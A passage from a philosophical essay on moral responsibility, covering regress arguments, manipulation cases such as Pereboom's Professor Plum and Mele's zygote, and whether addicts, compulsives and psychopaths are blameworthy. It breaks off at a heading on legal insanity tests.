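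On Kane's account, a person is ultimately responsible for an act only if she is responsible for anything that is a sufficient cause, condition or motive of it. So if the witness's character is a sufficient explanation of her answer, she must be at least partly responsible for her character through her past voluntary acts. If those acts also had sufficient causes, she must be responsible for those causes too, and so on. Because no human life is long enough for this to continue indefinitely, Kane concludes that, for her to be ultimately responsible, some of her acts must have had no sufficient cause or motive. He calls these self-forming actions. She must have had alternatives when she performed them, though not every time she acted of her own free will.

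In Kane's standard example, recounted on the website The Information Philosopher, a businesswoman on her way to an important meeting sees an assault in an alley. She has moral reasons to stop and help and career reasons to keep walking. Noise in her brain leaves undetermined which reasons she will act on. Either way, she acts for reasons she already had, and Kane argues that this gives her good grounds to take responsibility for what she does. Choices like this one gradually form her disposition to stop and help or to keep walking.

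Suppose we replay the scene with exactly the same past, and she walks on this time, though she stopped the first time. Nothing in her character, her reasons or her effort explains the difference, since these were all the same. Critics conclude that the difference is luck. Kane can answer that she wanted and tried to bring about each outcome, so neither was an accident. This makes it plausible that she is responsible for what she did, but it is less clear that she is responsible for doing that rather than the other thing, which is the responsibility the self-forming action had to provide. In a doctoral dissertation at the University of Ottawa, Fiorello (2025) extends Kane's theory to undercut the objection.

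Galen Strawson, the son of P. F. Strawson, thinks that nothing could stop the regress. His argument from 1994 runs roughly as follows:

1. When a person acts for reasons, she does what she does because of the way she is, mentally speaking.
2. So to be truly responsible for what she does, she must be truly responsible for the way she is, at least in the respects that matter to the act.
3. To be truly responsible for the way she is, she must have chosen, for reasons, to be that way.
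4. But she made that choice because of the way she was then, so she must have been truly responsible for that as well.
5. Nobody can have made an endless series of such choices.
6. So nobody is truly responsible for anything.

The argument doesn't assume determinism. Kane would deny the fourth step, because the businesswoman's character left open what she would choose. Strawson replies that she can't be any more responsible if chance settles her choice than if her character does.

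By "true" responsibility Strawson meant the kind that could make it just to send some people to eternal torment in hell and others to heaven. Unsurprisingly, nobody meets that standard. The second premise looks too strong for more modest purposes. We credit a carpenter with a table even though he didn't make the tree. Likewise, the witness may deserve some credit for what she did with a temperament she never chose. Strawson would reply that what she did with it also came from the way she was. That is true, but it refutes the modest claim only if credit for an act requires credit for everything that led to it, which Reid assumed about Cato and Frankfurt denied.

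### JoJo and Robert Harris

Susan Wolf's example of JoJo is a hard case for anyone who traces responsibility for a disposition to the agent's earlier choices. JoJo's father, the sadistic dictator of a small country, doted on him, gave him a special education and often took him along to observe his daily routine. As a man, JoJo sends people to prison or to the torture chamber on a whim. He loved and copied his father as a child, and we find no choice in his boyhood to which we could trace his cruelty.

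Wolf excuses JoJo because he lacks what she calls sanity, the ability to know what one is doing and whether it is right or wrong. The fact that he didn't create himself is not her reason, since in her view nobody creates themselves. Ordinary people are sane in this sense, so they can examine and correct the selves their upbringing gave them. In effect, Wolf replaces the second premise of Galen Strawson's argument, that we must be responsible for the way we are, with the weaker requirement that we be able to see what is wrong with the way we are.

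JoJo's excuse depends largely on whether he is really unable to see that what he does is wrong. He knows that his prisoners scream, and he would surely object if someone did the same to him. Wolf was willing to partly excuse slave owners of the 1850s, whose society encouraged what they did, but many readers will resist this. Some people who grew up in slave-owning families turned against slavery, which suggests that such an upbringing didn't prevent everyone from seeing that it was wrong. JoJo had fewer chances to hear another view, so his excuse is better, but it weakens each time a prisoner tells him plainly what he is doing.

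Gary Watson's *Responsibility and the Limits of Evil* (1987) discusses a real case, that of Robert Harris, and describes his murders first and his childhood later. In San Diego in 1978, Harris and his brother took a car from two sixteen-year-old boys to use in a bank robbery. Harris shot both boys dead and then ate the rest of their hamburgers. He had been born early, hours after his father kicked his pregnant mother in the stomach. His father beat him and his mother came to reject him, though his sister remembered an affectionate child who badly wanted love. At fourteen he went to a youth detention centre, where other inmates raped him several times. He came out hardened and began torturing animals.

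This history shows how Harris became cruel, but Watson didn't think it works like an ordinary excuse. It doesn't show that Harris acted in ignorance or was less cruel than he seemed. It makes him look like a victim as well as a murderer, so readers feel sympathy for him while still feeling anger. Many also have the unwelcome thought that they might have turned out the same in his place.

Watson saw a difficulty for P. F. Strawson's approach in the case of Harris. If resentment is partly a demand addressed to someone who could understand it, then a man who has put himself wholly outside the moral community may no longer be suitable to address. The worst people would then escape blame because they are so bad. One way to avoid this is to distinguish a man who can't understand the demand from one who understands it and laughs at it. On the evidence Watson gives, Harris looks more like a man who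 understands it.

The childhood could also matter by damaging his self-control. Smith, in *Gary Watson*, defends the ordinary distinction between failing to use a capacity for self-control and not having one. Watson had argued in 1977 that the distinction marks no real difference, because we can't explain in ordinary psychological terms why a person who had the capacity didn't use it. Smith answers that there may be nothing more to say than that the person failed to use it. Smith again tells the two cases apart by looking at slightly different situations. A person who has the capacity controls himself in some situations that closely resemble the actual one, for example by turning his attention to something else, while a person who lacks it does so only in situations much less like the actual one.

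On this account, Harris would have an excuse if the beatings had left him unable to check an impulse, but not if they left him with normal self-control and a settled contempt for other people, however terrible his upbringing was. Self-control seems the right test of what he could do. But it doesn't remove the thought that we might have turned out like him in his place, since people with normal self-control and decent values didn't earn the parents who helped to provide them.

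### Taking responsibility for a mechanism

Fischer and Ravizza also think that history matters, and they once wrote that tracing is what makes their theory "genuinely historical". Their requirement of ownership brings in history a second time, because a person has to take responsibility for a mechanism before it is her own. As Fischer describes the process, this happens gradually, in the course of a moral education. Parents react to a small child as if she were answerable for what she does, and she comes to see herself in the same light. In their 1998 book the two philosophers set three conditions:

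1. She sees herself as an agent, whose choices and movements make a difference to what happens.
2. She accepts that she is a fair target of the reactive attitudes for the way she uses this agency.
3. Her view of herself is based, in an appropriate way, on her evidence.

The last condition is meant partly to handle cases where a scientist implants the two beliefs along with everything else. A person takes responsibility for a kind of mechanism, not for each act separately. So if Ruth long ago took responsibility for her ordinary deliberation, that deliberation was her own when she signed, even though she never chose to be loyal.

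Because ownership depends on how a person sees herself, her opinions may affect whether she is responsible. Fischer and Ravizza discuss Mele's example of Phil, a committed hard determinist, who believes that determinism is true and that nobody is responsible for anything. If Phil sincerely thinks that it is never fair to resent anyone, himself included, he appears to fail the second condition, and he would then have escaped responsibility by forming a philosophical opinion. One could require only that he see himself as a fair target by the standards of the people around him, whatever he thinks of those standards. Phil would then meet the condition, but taking responsibility would involve much less than the name suggests.

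Ovenden (2018), in *Guidance control and the anti-akrasia chip*, argues that a person can take responsibility for a moderately reasons-responsive mechanism (one that responds suitably to reasons) and still lack guidance control. (Akrasia is acting against one's better judgement.) In Ovenden's counterexample, someone acts intentionally through such a mechanism, having taken responsibility for it, yet intuitively they don't guide the act.

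Suppose a dieter has a chip in her brain. When she judges that she should refuse a piece of cake but is about to give in, the chip makes her refuse. If she judged that she should eat it to please an elderly host, the chip would make sure she ate it. With the chip, her actions follow her view of the reasons more reliably than they ever did before, and she knows about the chip and endorses what it does. Still, when her resolve has collapsed and the chip makes her refuse, it is hard to believe that she is the one refusing.

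Fischer and Ravizza could trace the dieter's refusal to her decision to have the chip fitted, and she probably deserves some credit for that decision. But guidance control is supposed to belong to the refusal itself. The witness's honesty also keeps her from giving in, and it is part of what makes the oath matter to her as she thinks about her answer, whereas the chip takes over when the dieter's own reasons have stopped moving her. If that is the difference, a process is a person's own because of its role in her reasoning, and taking responsibility for it, in advance or afterwards, can't substitute for that role.

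### Pereboom's four cases and Mele's zygote

The incompatibilist Derk Pereboom uses manipulation to attack compatibilism as a whole. In his story Professor Plum murders Ms White for selfish reasons. Plum meets the main compatibilist conditions all at once. He acts from his own desires and character without constraint, he endorses the desire that moves him, his deliberation is moderately responsive to reasons, and he is able to grasp moral reasons and control himself by them. The story comes in four versions, which Buckareff (2025), in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, sets out:

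- **Case 1.** Just before Plum begins to deliberate, neuroscientists press a button that makes his reasoning more selfish. This guarantees that he decides to kill White, which he would not otherwise have done.
- **Case 2.** Neuroscientists created Plum and programmed him at the start of his life to reason selfishly much of the time, and as a result he decides to kill her.
- **Case 3.** Plum's family and community trained him rigorously to reason in that way.
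- **Case 4.** Plum is an ordinary man in a world where determinism is true.

Pereboom's argument is then:

1. Plum isn't responsible in Case 1.
2. No difference between one case and the next can explain, in a principled way, why he would lack responsibility in the earlier case and have it in the later one.
3. So Plum isn't responsible in Case 4.

If that is right, a person can meet every compatibilist condition and still not be responsible. Pereboom thinks the best explanation of all four verdicts is that factors beyond Plum's control determined his decision.

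Mele's zygote argument needs only one comparison. In a deterministic world, the goddess Diana wants a certain event to happen in thirty years' time. She knows the laws of nature and the whole state of the universe, so she can work out which zygote, placed in a woman named Mary, will grow into a man who brings the event about. She assembles it atom by atom. The man, Ernie, grows up healthy, reflective and self-controlled. Thirty years later he weighs his reasons, judges that a certain act is best, and performs it, as she had planned. The argument has two premises:

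1. Because of the way Diana produced his zygote, Ernie isn't morally responsible for anything he does.
2. As far as responsibility is concerned, there is no significant difference between the way Ernie's zygote came to exist and the way an ordinary human zygote comes to exist in a deterministic world.
3. So in a deterministic world nobody is morally responsible.

Mele presents the argument without committing himself to its conclusion. Nobody interferes with Ernie after conception, so a compatibilist can't object that someone tampered with his thinking. But for the same reason, the first premise is less obvious than the claim that Plum isn't responsible in Case 1.

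### Replies that find a difference

Michael McKenna called the two main kinds of reply soft-line and hard-line. Someone who gives a soft-line reply accepts that the manipulated agent isn't responsible but denies that he is like an ordinary agent in a deterministic world. Someone who gives a hard-line reply accepts that the two agents are alike and holds that both are responsible.

The obvious difference is that Plum has a manipulator, so opponents respond with cases that have none. In *Compatibilism, Manipulation, and the Hard-Line Reply*, Moore (2024) reports versions in which an unmanned machine or an electromagnetic field changes Plum's brain in the same way, and he seems no more responsible. Other philosophers have suggested that manipulation singles Plum out, while determinism applies to everybody equally. Their opponents imagine billions of manipulators, one for each person.

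Another soft-line reply is that manipulation bypasses a person's power to assess her own values. De Marco and Cyr (2024), in *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, illustrate this with two of Mele's characters. Chuck enjoyed torturing animals as a boy but had some qualms about it. He freely set about getting rid of those qualms, and he now kills a homeless man. Sally was one of the gentlest people alive until psychologists erased her values overnight and gave her Chuck's. She wakes up surprised that she wants to kill her neighbour, reflects that the desire fits her values perfectly, and does it that afternoon. Their motives are much the same, but many people would hold only Chuck responsible.

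Chuck helped to make his values, whereas Sally never had the chance to examine hers before they took hold. This explanation doesn't depend on there being a manipulator, so it also applies to a woman whom a freak electromagnetic event changes in the same way. But an influence that bypasses a person's capacity to examine it doesn't always excuse them. In Mele's example, Carl has sworn off snacks but sometimes gives in to a mild urge. He could have resisted the urge whether it arose in the normal way or from a subliminal message, so it would be odd if his responsibility for eating a biscuit depended on which it was.

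A bypassing view can therefore distinguish Case 1 from Case 4, but it gives no reason to excuse Ernie. Diana didn't bypass his power to assess values, because he had no such power when she made him, and he later acquired one and used it. All children pick up their first values before they can examine any. So someone who excuses Sally because of the bypass probably has to take the hard line about Ernie.

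Buckareff makes the strongest soft-line claim, that direct manipulation leaves Plum without any intentional agency that could be free or unfree. The argument starts from the causal theory of action, on which behaviour is intentional only if the agent's mental states cause it in the right way. Donald Davidson described a climber who wants to be rid of the man hanging from his rope, and the thought so unnerves him that his grip loosens. His desire causes the movement that would satisfy it, but he doesn't drop the man intentionally.

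An intention can also cause a movement in the wrong way when another agent controls the process between them. In Christopher Peacocke's example, a neurophysiologist reads a person's intentions and decides to produce exactly the nerve impulses that will carry them out. The person's body moves as intended, but only because the neurophysiologist chose to make it do so. Buckareff holds that Case 1 has the same structure, because a second agent intervenes directly in a neural process to guarantee the result. Replacing that agent with a programmed device would make no difference, since the device would only carry out its designer's intentions. Case 4 differs because its causes are ordinary ones, with no such intentions behind them.

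If Buckareff is right, Plum in Case 1 didn't murder White, and we can't use him to learn about people who do act. But Peacocke's neurophysiologist intervenes between the intention and the movement, whereas in Pereboom's later version of Case 1 the neuroscientists press their button once, before Plum starts to deliberate, and he then weighs his reasons and decides. A rumour that made Plum furious with White might have the same effect, and we would still say that he acted if he killed White because of it. Buckareff's claim is much more convincing about an earlier version, in which the neuroscientists could produce all of Plum's states from moment to moment.

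Buckareff's argument is also limited to direct manipulation, and he likens Mele's zygote case to Case 2, which he leaves aside. Turyn (2026), in *Masked Abilities and the Four-Case Manipulation Argument*, likewise separates Case 1 from Case 2, arguing that the neuroscientists mask Plum's ability to decide for reasons, which determinism alone doesn't do. Turyn has to add a clause about history, because a paramedic who can't reach a dying man isn't to blame if someone else handcuffed him to a streetlight, but is to blame if he handcuffed himself so that the man would die. An opponent who concedes all this can restart the argument from Case 2.

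### Replies that accept responsibility in both cases

Hard-liners expect such repairs to continue indefinitely. Whatever difference a compatibilist finds, someone can describe a new case without it. Khoury argues that compatibilists should have expected this, because they believe that some deterministic process is sufficient for responsible agency. If it is sufficient, it can't matter whether nature or a villain started it. Frankfurt drew the same conclusion. In a passage Moore quotes, he says that a manipulator may give a person a whole new character, and that the person is then responsible for the choices it leads to. Circumstances we don't control shape all of us, and Frankfurt thought it irrelevant whether anyone planned them.

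To make it easier to accept that a manipulated agent can be responsible, hard-liners describe people whom we already hold responsible for traits they didn't choose. In one example, a child named Ann watches helplessly as a parent dies slowly of cancer. The experience forms her adult character, and we treat that character as hers. Hard-liners also ask us to look at the decision from the agent's side. Sofia Jeppsson uses the Hologram Doctor, a fictional character programmed by an engineer. Viewers who follow his stories see him weighing reasons and mostly forget about the program. McKenna describes the manipulated agent Plum's capacity for remorse and long moral development, so that he seems less like a device and more like somebody we might know.

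Such details change how people react, but the new reaction isn't obviously more reliable. Viewers who forget that an engineer programmed the Doctor are overlooking the fact that was supposed to matter. Hard-liners can fairly reply that a thought experiment with only the button, and nothing about Plum's reasons, is just as one-sided.

Moore's own objection uses the Body Manipulator, a mad scientist who begins by moving only Plum's arm, so that Plum shoots White without wanting to. Everyone agrees that Plum isn't responsible. The scientist then intervenes earlier and earlier in the causal chain, one step at a time, until he is manipulating Plum's brain as well. Moore argues that, intuitively, Plum still isn't responsible.

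A hard-liner has a good answer to this. When the scientist moves only Plum's arm, Plum's judgement plays no part in the shooting. At some point along the chain, Plum begins to consider whether to kill White and decides to do it for reasons he accepts, which is what compatibilists think responsibility consists in. So something important can change even though each step is small.

The hard line is much easier to believe about Ernie than about Sally. Sally was gentle for forty years before the psychologists destroyed her values overnight, so her friends will say that the killer isn't the woman they knew. Ernie's values are the only ones he has ever had, and he has examined them as carefully as anyone does. If he learned about Diana, he might be shaken without wanting to change any of them. It is therefore possible to excuse Sally because she lost her own values and still hold Ernie responsible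 for acting on his.

Anyone who holds this mixed view must accept that Ernie is to blame for something that Diana arranged before he was born. This is less troubling than it sounds, because blaming Diana doesn't require blaming Ernie less. We don't blame a hired killer less because someone else planned the murder, and Ernie's victims could likewise resent both him and Diana. They might be more hesitant to punish him than to resent him, since he could say, as the callous man might, that he had no part in choosing the character for which he would suffer.

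## Addiction, compulsion and psychopathy

A philosopher can stipulate that a thief's urge is irresistible, or that nothing could make a callous man care, but a doctor or judge has to find out whether this is true of a particular person. People with addictions, obsessive-compulsive disorder or kleptomania are the usual examples of people who see a reason but can't act on it, which is a failure of reactivity. Psychopaths are the usual example of people who can't see moral reasons at all, which is a failure of receptivity. Neither group fits the philosophers' stipulated cases as neatly as one might expect.

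### Whether craving is irresistible

In 1812 the physician Benjamin Rush repeated a drinker's claim that he would walk in front of a firing cannon to reach a keg of rum. In *Addiction between compulsion and choice*, Holton and Berridge (2014) find it very hard to believe a similar story about an alcoholic who chopped off his hand so that someone would give him brandy. They add that many theorists still hold a less dramatic version of the view behind such stories, in which addiction is a brain disease that removes control and should be treated rather than condemned.

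The philosopher Hanna Pickard argues instead, in *Psychopathology and the Ability to Do Otherwise* (2013), that addicts, agoraphobics and kleptomaniacs all keep the ability to do otherwise, and that addiction impairs control "without extinguishing it". Her later paper, *Craving for drugs* (2024), sets out much of the evidence about addiction, beginning with studies of rats.

In early experiments, rats alone in a chamber could press a lever for unlimited cocaine. They neglected food and water, and within three weeks 90% of them had died. Serge Ahmed added a second lever that delivered sweet water, and about 90% of his rats chose the water over the drug, including rats that had long been taking increasing amounts of cocaine. Making rats wait longer for both rewards shifts their choices towards the drug. When Marco Venniro and colleagues offered rats the company of another rat, almost all of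 them chose company. Pickard concludes that the rats in the early experiments died because they had nothing better to do in an empty cage, not because cocaine was irresistible.

People with addictions also adjust what they do. Buying illegal drugs takes planning, and smokers on both long and short flights start to crave a cigarette near the end, when they expect to smoke soon. Pickard imagines an alcoholic who is about to drink a glass of vodka when a bartender he trusts tells him it contains poison. He may drink if the dose is small, but nobody will drink if the dose is large enough, however strong the craving. She infers that no desire is literally irresistible, because what a person does out of desire also depends on what he believes.

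The poison example establishes less than Pickard needs. Mele's agoraphobe would leave his house if it were on fire, but this hardly shows he could have left for his daughter's wedding. A lethal dose of poison is as drastic an incentive as a fire. To learn whether an addict could have abstained on an ordinary evening, we need to know how he responds to ordinary incentives.

### Paying people to abstain

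Clinics have tested this with contingency management. According to *Treatment of stimulant use disorder*, patients receive a gift card, a voucher or a chance to win a prize when they meet a specific goal, most often a urine test that shows no stimulants.

*Contingency Management for Patients Receiving Medication for Opioid Use Disorder* pools the results of such studies. Of 22 studies of stimulant use, 18 found a statistically significant effect on abstinence. On average, outcomes with rewards were 0.70 standard deviations better than without them (95% confidence interval 0.49 to 0.92), so about 76% of the patients offered rewards did better than the average patient in the comparison groups. For illicit opioids, the difference was 0.58 standard deviations and the share was about 72%.

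The evidence on opioids is less consistent than these figures suggest. Ainscough, McNeill and colleagues (2017), in *Contingency Management interventions for non-prescribed drug use during treatment for opiate addiction*, found that rewards reduced cocaine and tobacco use, but found no evidence that they reduced non-prescribed opiate use. It is also unclear how long the benefits last. *Targeting Addiction Treatment Engagement* cites a meta-analysis in which patients were more likely to be abstinent a year after contingency management than after other treatments. However, *Use of a sequential multiple assignment randomized trial to test contingency management* cites larger effects in shorter programmes, which suggests that the effect may fade.

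A voucher is a much smaller incentive than escaping a fire. If a man goes without cocaine for two months to win small prizes, it is hard to maintain that his craving was irresistible during those months. But the trials compare groups, and they don't show that a patient who kept using could have stopped. *Real‐World Implementation of Contingency Management and Benefits of a Controlled Environment* reports that the first 17 participants at a small clinic averaged only 2.2 consecutive weeks of abstinence. The standard deviation was 3.2 weeks, so the length of abstinence evidently varied a lot between participants. Those who had recently left a hospital or another controlled setting averaged 8.3 weeks.

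The success of small rewards is also puzzling because many of these patients had presumably not stopped for their health, their jobs or their children, yet they stopped for a voucher. Pickard suggests that a small reward may work by prompting people to deliberate, which gives their longer-term concerns more weight. If so, a person may be able to act on a minor reason that is immediate and certain but fail to act on a far weightier, distant one. This counts against Fischer and Ravizza's claim that a mechanism that can react to one sufficient reason can react to them all. The trials are good evidence that people with addictions have some control, but a man's response to a voucher doesn't show that he could have responded to his daughter's distress.

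### Recovery and the brain-disease reply

Critics of the brain-disease view also point out that most people with addictions recover, many without treatment. Much of their evidence comes from a large American survey, the National Epidemiologic Survey on Alcohol and Related Conditions. About nine in ten respondents identified as having been dependent on alcohol had gone into remission at some point.

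Heilig, MacKillop and colleagues (2021) give the best reply in *Addiction as a brain disease revised*. They doubt that everyone in such surveys was addicted, and they cite a study in which interviewers asked people twice, five years apart, whether they had *ever* been dependent on alcohol. Anyone who had been dependent by the first interview should have met the criteria again at the second. Among people recruited from treatment units, about 90% of the women and 95% of the men who met the criteria the first time did so again, compared with only about 30% of the women and 65% of the men in a community sample. Some apparent recoveries may therefore be cases where the original diagnosis was doubtful.

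Outcomes are much worse for opioid addiction. After 10 to 30 years, fewer than 30% of surviving patients are stably abstinent, and people with opioid addiction die at about 15 times the rate of the general population.

These figures show that a severe addiction can last for decades, but not that people who never stopped were unable to. Recovery over several years also doesn't show that someone could have refused a drink on a given night.

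Heilig and colleagues argue that changes in the brain make bad choices more likely and damage the capacity to choose well, but "do not annihilate" it. Most people with addictions can still choose well much of the time. Heilig and colleagues explain that researchers who call drug use compulsive usually mean that it persists despite harmful consequences, not that the person is unable to do anything else.

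This is close to Pickard's own position on control. The remaining dispute is mostly about whether to call addiction a brain disease. In *Addiction and the Meaning of Disease*, Pickard guesses that it is one in some cases and not in others. Levy (2013), in *Addiction is Not a Brain Disease (and it Matters)*, says that it isn't one, because the brain changes impair people only in certain surroundings. Pickard's book *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing but Cocaine?* (2026) rejects the assumption that addiction must be either a brain disease or a moral failing, according to New Books Network's *What Would You Do Alone in a Cage with Nothing But Cocaine*. For questions of blame, the label matters less than how much control is left, on which the two sides largely agree.

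Pickard adopts Chandra Sripada's explanation of why people who sincerely want to abstain so often relapse, even if their cravings are resistible. To control a craving, a person has to notice it, direct her attention elsewhere and reason about what to do, and each of these processes sometimes fails at random. The more often she has to control a craving, the more likely it is that at least one attempt will fail.

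Suppose that her self-control works 99 times out of 100, and that each attempt is independent of the others. The chance that she resists 100 cravings in a row is 0.99^100, or about 37%. For 500 cravings it is less than 1%. She could have resisted any one of them, and yet a relapse was almost certain. (The numbers are invented, and real lapses are unlikely to be independent, since one bad day may bring several.)

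### What blame requires when control is weak

Gary Watson described three women who each take a drink that will leave them unfit to meet their obligations. The reckless woman thinks the drink is worth it. The weak-willed woman thinks it isn't, but gives in. The compulsive woman also thinks it isn't, but can't resist. Watson doubted that the weak-willed woman was any more able to resist at the time than the compulsive woman. Hieronymi (2007) explains in *Rational Capacity as a Condition on Blame* that Watson instead proposed calling a desire compulsive if even a person with normal self-control couldn't have resisted it. The weak-willed woman may then be to blame even if she couldn't have resisted, as long as she could and should have developed normal self-control.

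By Watson's standard, a single drink or dose is rarely compulsive. Pickard cites studies in which people with addictions describe their cravings as no stronger than their other desires. In a brain-imaging study by Leonie Koban and colleagues, heavy smokers and people with alcohol and cocaine disorders responded to drug cues much as healthy people respond to food. But even a person with normal self-control might fail if she had to resist such desires many times a day for months. The standard therefore gives more reason to excuse someone for failing to stay abstinent all year than for drinking on a particular evening.

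Hieronymi doubts that blaming someone requires that they had the specific ability to do better. We expect a teacher to teach well and a tenor to sing in tune even if they can't do so yet, and people usually acquire abilities by trying to meet demands that are beyond them. She sees no reason to treat moral demands differently. On her view, a person must have the general capacities needed for relationships with others to be open to blame, such as forming intentions and recognising that other people are conscious, but needn't have been able to meet the particular demand.

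The comparison explains how we can reasonably *expect* more of someone than she can do now. It is less convincing as a justification for the sanctions that often come with blame. We may tell a tenor that he is flat, but few people would think it fair to fine him for it if he had practised as hard as he could. The thief can similarly complain when a court punishes him for stealing if he tried to stop himself and couldn't.

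Others think the addict's limited control is only part of his excuse. *Craving and Control* (2023) argues that addicts lack full responsibility both because their cravings are not integrated into who they are in the way that directly grounds responsibility and because they don't have enough control over their conduct. Together, these reasons distinguish Frankfurt's willing addict, who has only the second, from the unwilling addict, who has both.

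Pickard accepts that addicts make choices, but she doesn't think we have to condemn them. In a passage reproduced in Memoirs of Addicted Brain's *Addiction as choice*, she writes that people who respond to addicts have choices too, and that addiction can reduce both control and responsibility. In *Agency in the absence of reason-responsiveness*, Ayob (2020) objects to Pickard's similar view of personality disorders, arguing that behaviour may be voluntary only in a thin sense if the person isn't responding to reasons. That seems right. Someone may be able to refrain in principle, as Pickard describes, but if her grasp of reasons makes little difference to whether she does, she lacks much of what makes blame appropriate.

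### Obsessive-compulsive disorder and kleptomania

People with obsessive-compulsive disorder fit the philosophers' picture of compulsion better than most addicts do. Heilig and colleagues describe patients who wash their hands until they injure their skin, although they consciously want to stop. If they try to resist, their anxiety grows until they can't get rid of it. By contrast, someone who drinks heavily may not want to stop at the time.

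A test from Michael S. Moore, a philosopher of criminal law, may capture this difference. List (2023), in *Mechanical Choices*, explains that Moore judges whether a person could have done otherwise by asking whether two statements are true:

1. If she had chosen to act otherwise, she would have done so.
2. If she had wanted to badly enough, she would have chosen to act otherwise.

Many patients want very badly to stop washing and still don't choose to stop, so they seem to fail the test. Ruth, who conceals her firm's faults out of loyalty, seems to pass it, because she would have chosen to report the leaking valve if she had wanted to badly enough. The test therefore gives us the distinction we lacked when we compared her with Mele's agoraphobe. But the result depends heavily on what "badly enough" means. If it means "as badly as it would take", almost everyone passes, including the patients.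 List also objects that a person can pass the test even when it was impossible for her to do otherwise, and that we can't plausibly blame her in that case.

Even compulsive washers have some control. In a standard treatment, exposure and response prevention, a patient touches something she thinks is contaminated and then doesn't wash, and she learns that the anxiety eventually fades. The treatment can work only if some patients are able to refrain. But the patient has a therapist's help and usually begins with easier tasks, so her success doesn't show that she could have refrained alone at home a month earlier.

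There is much less evidence about kleptomania, although philosophers often mention it. The American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual describes a recurrent *failure* to resist impulses to steal things that the person doesn't need, without claiming that the person is unable to resist them. It also notes that people with the disorder generally avoid stealing when they would be arrested immediately. Most real kleptomaniacs are therefore reactive to at least one strong reason. There may be few real people like the thief who took the scarf, whose urge was stronger than any effort he could make.

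### Moral understanding in psychopathy

Psychologists usually identify psychopaths with a checklist of traits such as callousness, habitual lying and impulsiveness. It is harder to measure whether psychopaths understand morality. *Psychopaths and blame* (Levy, 2013) describes a task, first designed for children, that many researchers have used to test this. Children as young as three say that talking in class is acceptable if the teacher allows it, but that hitting someone is wrong whatever the teacher says. They thus distinguish moral rules from conventional ones, which depend on an authority.

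In 1995 James Blair tested whether ten psychopaths and ten other patients in British secure hospitals distinguished moral wrongs from breaches of convention. The psychopaths did not. Blair attributed this to their lack of empathy, because someone unaffected by other people's suffering may see no more reason to avoid hurting them than to avoid parking on a double yellow line.

But the psychopaths said that breaking *any* of the rules was wrong, even with permission. This is the opposite of the mistake this explanation predicts, which is to say that hitting people would be fine with permission. Blair thought that they wanted to look reformed so that the hospital would release them. He may be right, but in that case their answers are weak evidence of what they believed.

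In 2012, Eyal Aharoni and colleagues asked 109 prisoners to sort a list of acts by whether they were wrong regardless of the rules. They told the prisoners in advance that exactly half were, so that nobody could make a good impression by condemning everything. Prisoners with higher total psychopathy scores did no worse. Those with more of the emotional traits of psychopathy, such as callousness, did somewhat worse, and more intelligent prisoners did better.

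Levy objects that the researchers had changed the question. On his reading, prisoners had to judge what most people would think, which an anthropologist can do for a community whose morality she doesn't share. Levy's point is good, but it shows only that the prisoners might have passed without moral understanding, not that they lacked it. Since Blair's study was so small and his participants may have been pretending, neither study settles whether psychopaths have moral understanding.

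Later research suggests that any deficit is modest or selective. In a 2018 meta-analysis, Marshall, Watts and Lilienfeld found that psychopathy was only weakly related to moral judgement, with correlations between 0.1 and 0.2, which account for at most 4% of the variation between people. *Beyond Trolleyology* reviews studies of moral dilemmas that measure sensitivity to consequences separately from sensitivity to moral norms. People with more psychopathic traits were reliably less sensitive to norms, while the results for consequences were mixed. Most of these participants were online workers or students, so the findings may not apply to psychopaths in prison.

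*Impact of Psychopathy on Moral Judgments about Causing Fear and Physical Harm* reports a narrower gap. People with high and low psychopathy scores gave similar answers about physically hurting someone to achieve a goal. But those with high scores judged threatening a person no worse than an act that neither frightened nor hurt anyone. Like Tony, who recognised everybody's pain except his neighbour's as a reason, they have a gap in an otherwise normal grasp of reasons.

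For other people, the problem may lie in acting on their judgements. Tassy, Deruelle and colleagues (2013), in *High levels of psychopathic traits alters moral choice but not moral judgment*, studied 102 students and found that those with more psychopathic traits differed from the others in what they said they would do, but not in what they judged to be right. That could be a failure of reactivity, or the students may have cared less about doing what was right.

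Fischer and Ravizza hold that a responsible person must recognise some moral reasons, and most psychopaths probably do. Levy cites studies in which psychopaths score lower than other people on questions about harm and fairness but about the same on loyalty and authority. If Todd and Tognazzini are right that a person is responsible only if he can recognise the particular reason he ignored, a psychopath could be responsible for betraying his gang but not for terrifying a stranger.

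### Levy and Talbert on blaming psychopaths

Levy argues that we should largely excuse many psychopaths even if they know the moral rules. He thinks that what we resent in an act depends on what the person intended and which reasons the person was aware of. Most people who hurt someone for money know that they are causing a morally significant kind of distress, but they give it too little weight. A psychopath may know that his victim is distressed, but he can't see this as a distinctively moral reason to stop, so he doesn't ignore that reason as other offenders do.

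Levy imagines a psychopath in a slave-owning society who breaks a local rule by not helping to hunt down an escaped slave. We don't blame him, because the rule isn't a genuine moral requirement. But from the psychopath's point of view, breaking that rule is no different from breaking the rule against assault. Levy concludes that his ignorance excuses him in both cases.

Levy's other argument starts from the claim that killing a person is worse than killing most animals, partly because it cuts off her plans for the future. Many psychopaths seem unable to imagine themselves in the past or future in the way such plans require. One prisoner said he was going to have careers in cooking, surgery, flying and architecture, although he wasn't qualified for any of them. Another said he felt no worse about the people he had hurt than about squashing a bug. Levy argues that if such a man can't grasp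 what it is to have a life with plans, he can't intend the special wrong of destroying one.

Levy admits that this wouldn't excuse the "snakes in suits", psychopaths who plan well enough to succeed in business. He also allows that psychopathy may be a matter of degree, in which case blame should vary too.

In papers beginning in 2008, Matthew Talbert argues that psychopaths can deserve blame even if they are blind to moral reasons. A psychopath can judge what counts as a reason for doing something. If he knows that a woman is in pain and begging him to stop, and he carries on because he wants her money, he treats her pain and her objections as if they didn't matter. Talbert thinks she can properly resent this contempt. She couldn't properly resent a tiger that hurt her just as badly, in his view, because a tiger can't judge that her interests count for nothing.

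Talbert's view better explains Levy's slave example. The psychopath who stays at home harms nobody and shows no disregard for the escaped slave, so there is nothing to resent, whatever he understands. When he assaults someone, he shows disregard, so the two acts differ even if they feel the same to him.

The man who compared his victims to a bug is a harder case. Talbert would say that he expressed extreme contempt, and Levy would say that he didn't understand what he had destroyed. One way to decide between them is to look at how he reacts when somebody wrongs him. If he resents people who cheat him or ruin his plans, he understands that such things matter and has decided that they matter only for him. By the same test, JoJo, the dictator's son, would not count as ignorant either. But if the man can't see even his own future as worth protecting, Levy has the better case.

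Talbert's argument is mainly about whether the victim's resentment is fitting. It doesn't follow that the state may punish the psychopath as severely as someone who could have understood. A person who accepts Talbert's view of resentment can still think Levy's evidence should reduce the sentence.

### Legal tests of insanity

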